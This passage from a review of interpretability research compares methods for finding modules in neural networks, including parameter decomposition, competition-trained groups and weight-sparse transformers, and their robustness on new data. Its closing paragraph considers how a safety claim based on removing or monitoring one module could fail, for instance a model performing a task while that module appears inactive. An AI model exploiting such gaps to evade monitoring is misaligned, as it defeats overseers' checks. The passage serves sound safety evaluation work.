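Competition made the groups usable one at a time. When Rossigneux and Haroun trained a network with the same competition terms but left all the groups active, the winners still reflected the classes, but the network worked less well with only the winning group on. They conclude that a group must work alone during training to work alone afterwards.

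Rossigneux and Haroun offer the match between groups and recognizable categories as evidence of interpretability. A researcher can learn from this match which images a group handles, but not how it recognizes them. Most of their experiments modularized only one layer, which they say is not enough to claim modular computation across the whole network.

### Parts that are not neurons, heads or layers

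All these methods start with groups of neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that neurons, attention heads and layers do not always correspond to separate computations, so even a perfect test of such groups may examine the wrong parts of the network. Parameter decomposition instead writes the network's weights as a sum of components, only a few of which are needed on any given input.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in early 2025. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the method aimed for simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for each input. It estimated each component's importance from gradients, then ran the network with only the top few components and trained them to reproduce the original network's output.

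The stochastic version reduced the computation this required by using rank-one components. Each one reads the activations along one direction and writes its result along another. A second network predicts how much each component matters for a given input, and training tests these predictions by randomly weakening components with low predicted importance. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses the same form, in which a component's predicted importance determines when it participates.

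The adversarial version, from Bushnaq and colleagues, adds the stricter test described earlier, which looks for the most damaging combination of removals. Suppose two components push the output equally far in opposite directions. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes everything unimportant at once might discard both. Removing only one would change the output, so the stricter test counts both as important.

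In this approach, a network is modular if it uses different parts on different inputs, even if those parts don't serve different tasks. In the two-track network, the four weights from the inputs to each hidden neuron form a rank-one component. If x1 is larger than x2, h2 is inactive and stays inactive however much we shrink its incoming weights. Each input therefore needs only two of the four components, one from each track. The method would treat h1 and h2 as separate parts, although they compute one difference together. We could merge their components into a single rank-one component, but every input would need it, and the adversarial version of the method penalizes components that the network needs often. To recover the tracks, we would need another step that groups components. Bushnaq and colleagues provide such a step but rarely used it, because they found most individual components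 interpretable.

They decomposed 24 weight matrices in the four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model mentioned earlier. Of the 38,912 components available, 9,972 were active on the data, and the model needed an average of 205 of these active components (2.1%) at each position in a text.

The decomposition reproduced the model only approximately. The original model's loss was 2.71. When the researchers kept only the components to which the method assigned any importance at each position, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 11.8% of its training. When they randomly weakened the unimportant components instead of removing them, the loss was 2.84, which the model had reached after 26.9% of its training. An explanation based on these components therefore leaves out some of what the model learned.

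To test automated understanding of individual components, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a component was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They compared the components with transcoders, which imitate a network's layers using units that are active on few inputs. When the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, the components did about as well as the best alternative, transcoders trained to imitate each layer, and better than transcoders trained on the network's final output.

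The components had a clearer advantage in stability, which matters because a count of modules means little if it depends mainly on how many the researcher allows. The method kept using between 6,500 and 7,000 components as the number available varied from half to four times the original. The number of units that transcoders used grew almost in proportion to the number available, because they split broad features into narrower ones.

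Attention heads show why the choice of unit matters. Several heads in the model attended to the previous token. One in the second layer usually did so, but a researcher who treated it as the module for that job would miss the others. Two components that spanned several heads were active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens and interacted most strongly at short distances. Ablating one of them greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other components of the same kind had little effect. This supports a claim about what removing the component does, but the component is active on nearly every token, so it does not fit the idea of a part that the network uses only occasionally.

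Bushnaq and colleagues also used their analysis to hand-edit the weights involved in predicting emotions, and they report that the model changed as intended. An edit with a predictable effect is stronger evidence that people understand a model than a label that fits some examples, but the researchers present this one as a proof of concept. They are not confident that their penalties are the best choice, and their model is tiny compared with current commercial ones.

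### Weight-sparse transformers

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed as much of the network as they could while preserving its performance on simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the right quotation mark. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with a similar loss.

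The researchers could trace some of these circuits by hand from input to output, which is more direct evidence of human understanding than circuit size. But they chose the tasks and judged for themselves whether they had understood the circuits. Sparser weights also made models less capable, and the researchers struggled to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

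These experiments measured how few parts were enough for a task, not whether the whole network divides into modules. A network can have few connections without forming separate groups, and the small circuits for two tasks may overlap. The results support the claim that people can understand some behaviours in isolation, but not the claim that removing one circuit would leave every other ability intact.

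### Do modules stay separate on new data?

A module that researchers identify on one dataset may not behave as a module on another. We can add a neuron to the original two-track network that connects the first track to the second:

g = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 0.9)
y2 = h3 + h4 + 10g

If x1 and x2 never differ by more than 0.9 in the test data, g is always zero and the tracks pass every causal test. If the inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, g is active on 1% of them, and a test on 100 random inputs has a 37% chance of missing it. But if the inputs are always either 0 or 1, g is active half the time and raises y2 by 1 each time.

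This connection can be seen in the weights regardless of the data. A structural measure has an advantage over causal tests here, because if no path leads from one part of a network to another, the first part cannot affect the second on any input. But this guarantee seldom applies to trained networks, and a low n-cut does not provide it. In this network, a few connections between the parts are enough to make y2 wrong on half the inputs.

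Few of the experiments test whether the modules of one trained network keep their roles on new data. Rossigneux and Haroun repeated their main experiment on two random selections of ImageNet classes and obtained similar results, but they trained new networks each time. Their results therefore show that the training method works on other data, but not that a particular module keeps its role. Han and colleagues came closer by selecting neurons on one task and ablating them on others, but they had chosen the tasks' domains in advance.

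One reason Bushnaq and colleagues give for decomposing weights is that methods based on activations make it hard to predict how a model will behave on data unlike those used to study it. The weights do not change with the data, but the decomposition still depends on the text researchers use to decide which components matter. If that text lacks certain unusual inputs, parts of the model needed only for those inputs would seem unimportant.

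The decomposition was fairly robust to a weak adversarial search but not to a strong one. The tests searched for the most damaging way to weaken "unimportant" components and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original. The difference, where 0 means identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, but these results mean that whether a component counts as "unimportant" depends on how hard someone looks for a counterexample.

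Suppose a developer makes the safety claim that a model cannot perform a dangerous task because they removed the responsible module. Showing that the ablation is selective on ordinary prompts would support the claim only for similar prompts. The developer would also need to test unusual inputs, search for prompts that bring the ability back, and check how quickly retraining restores it. To support a claim that monitoring one module is enough, the developer would instead need to look for cases where the model performs the task while that module appears inactive.
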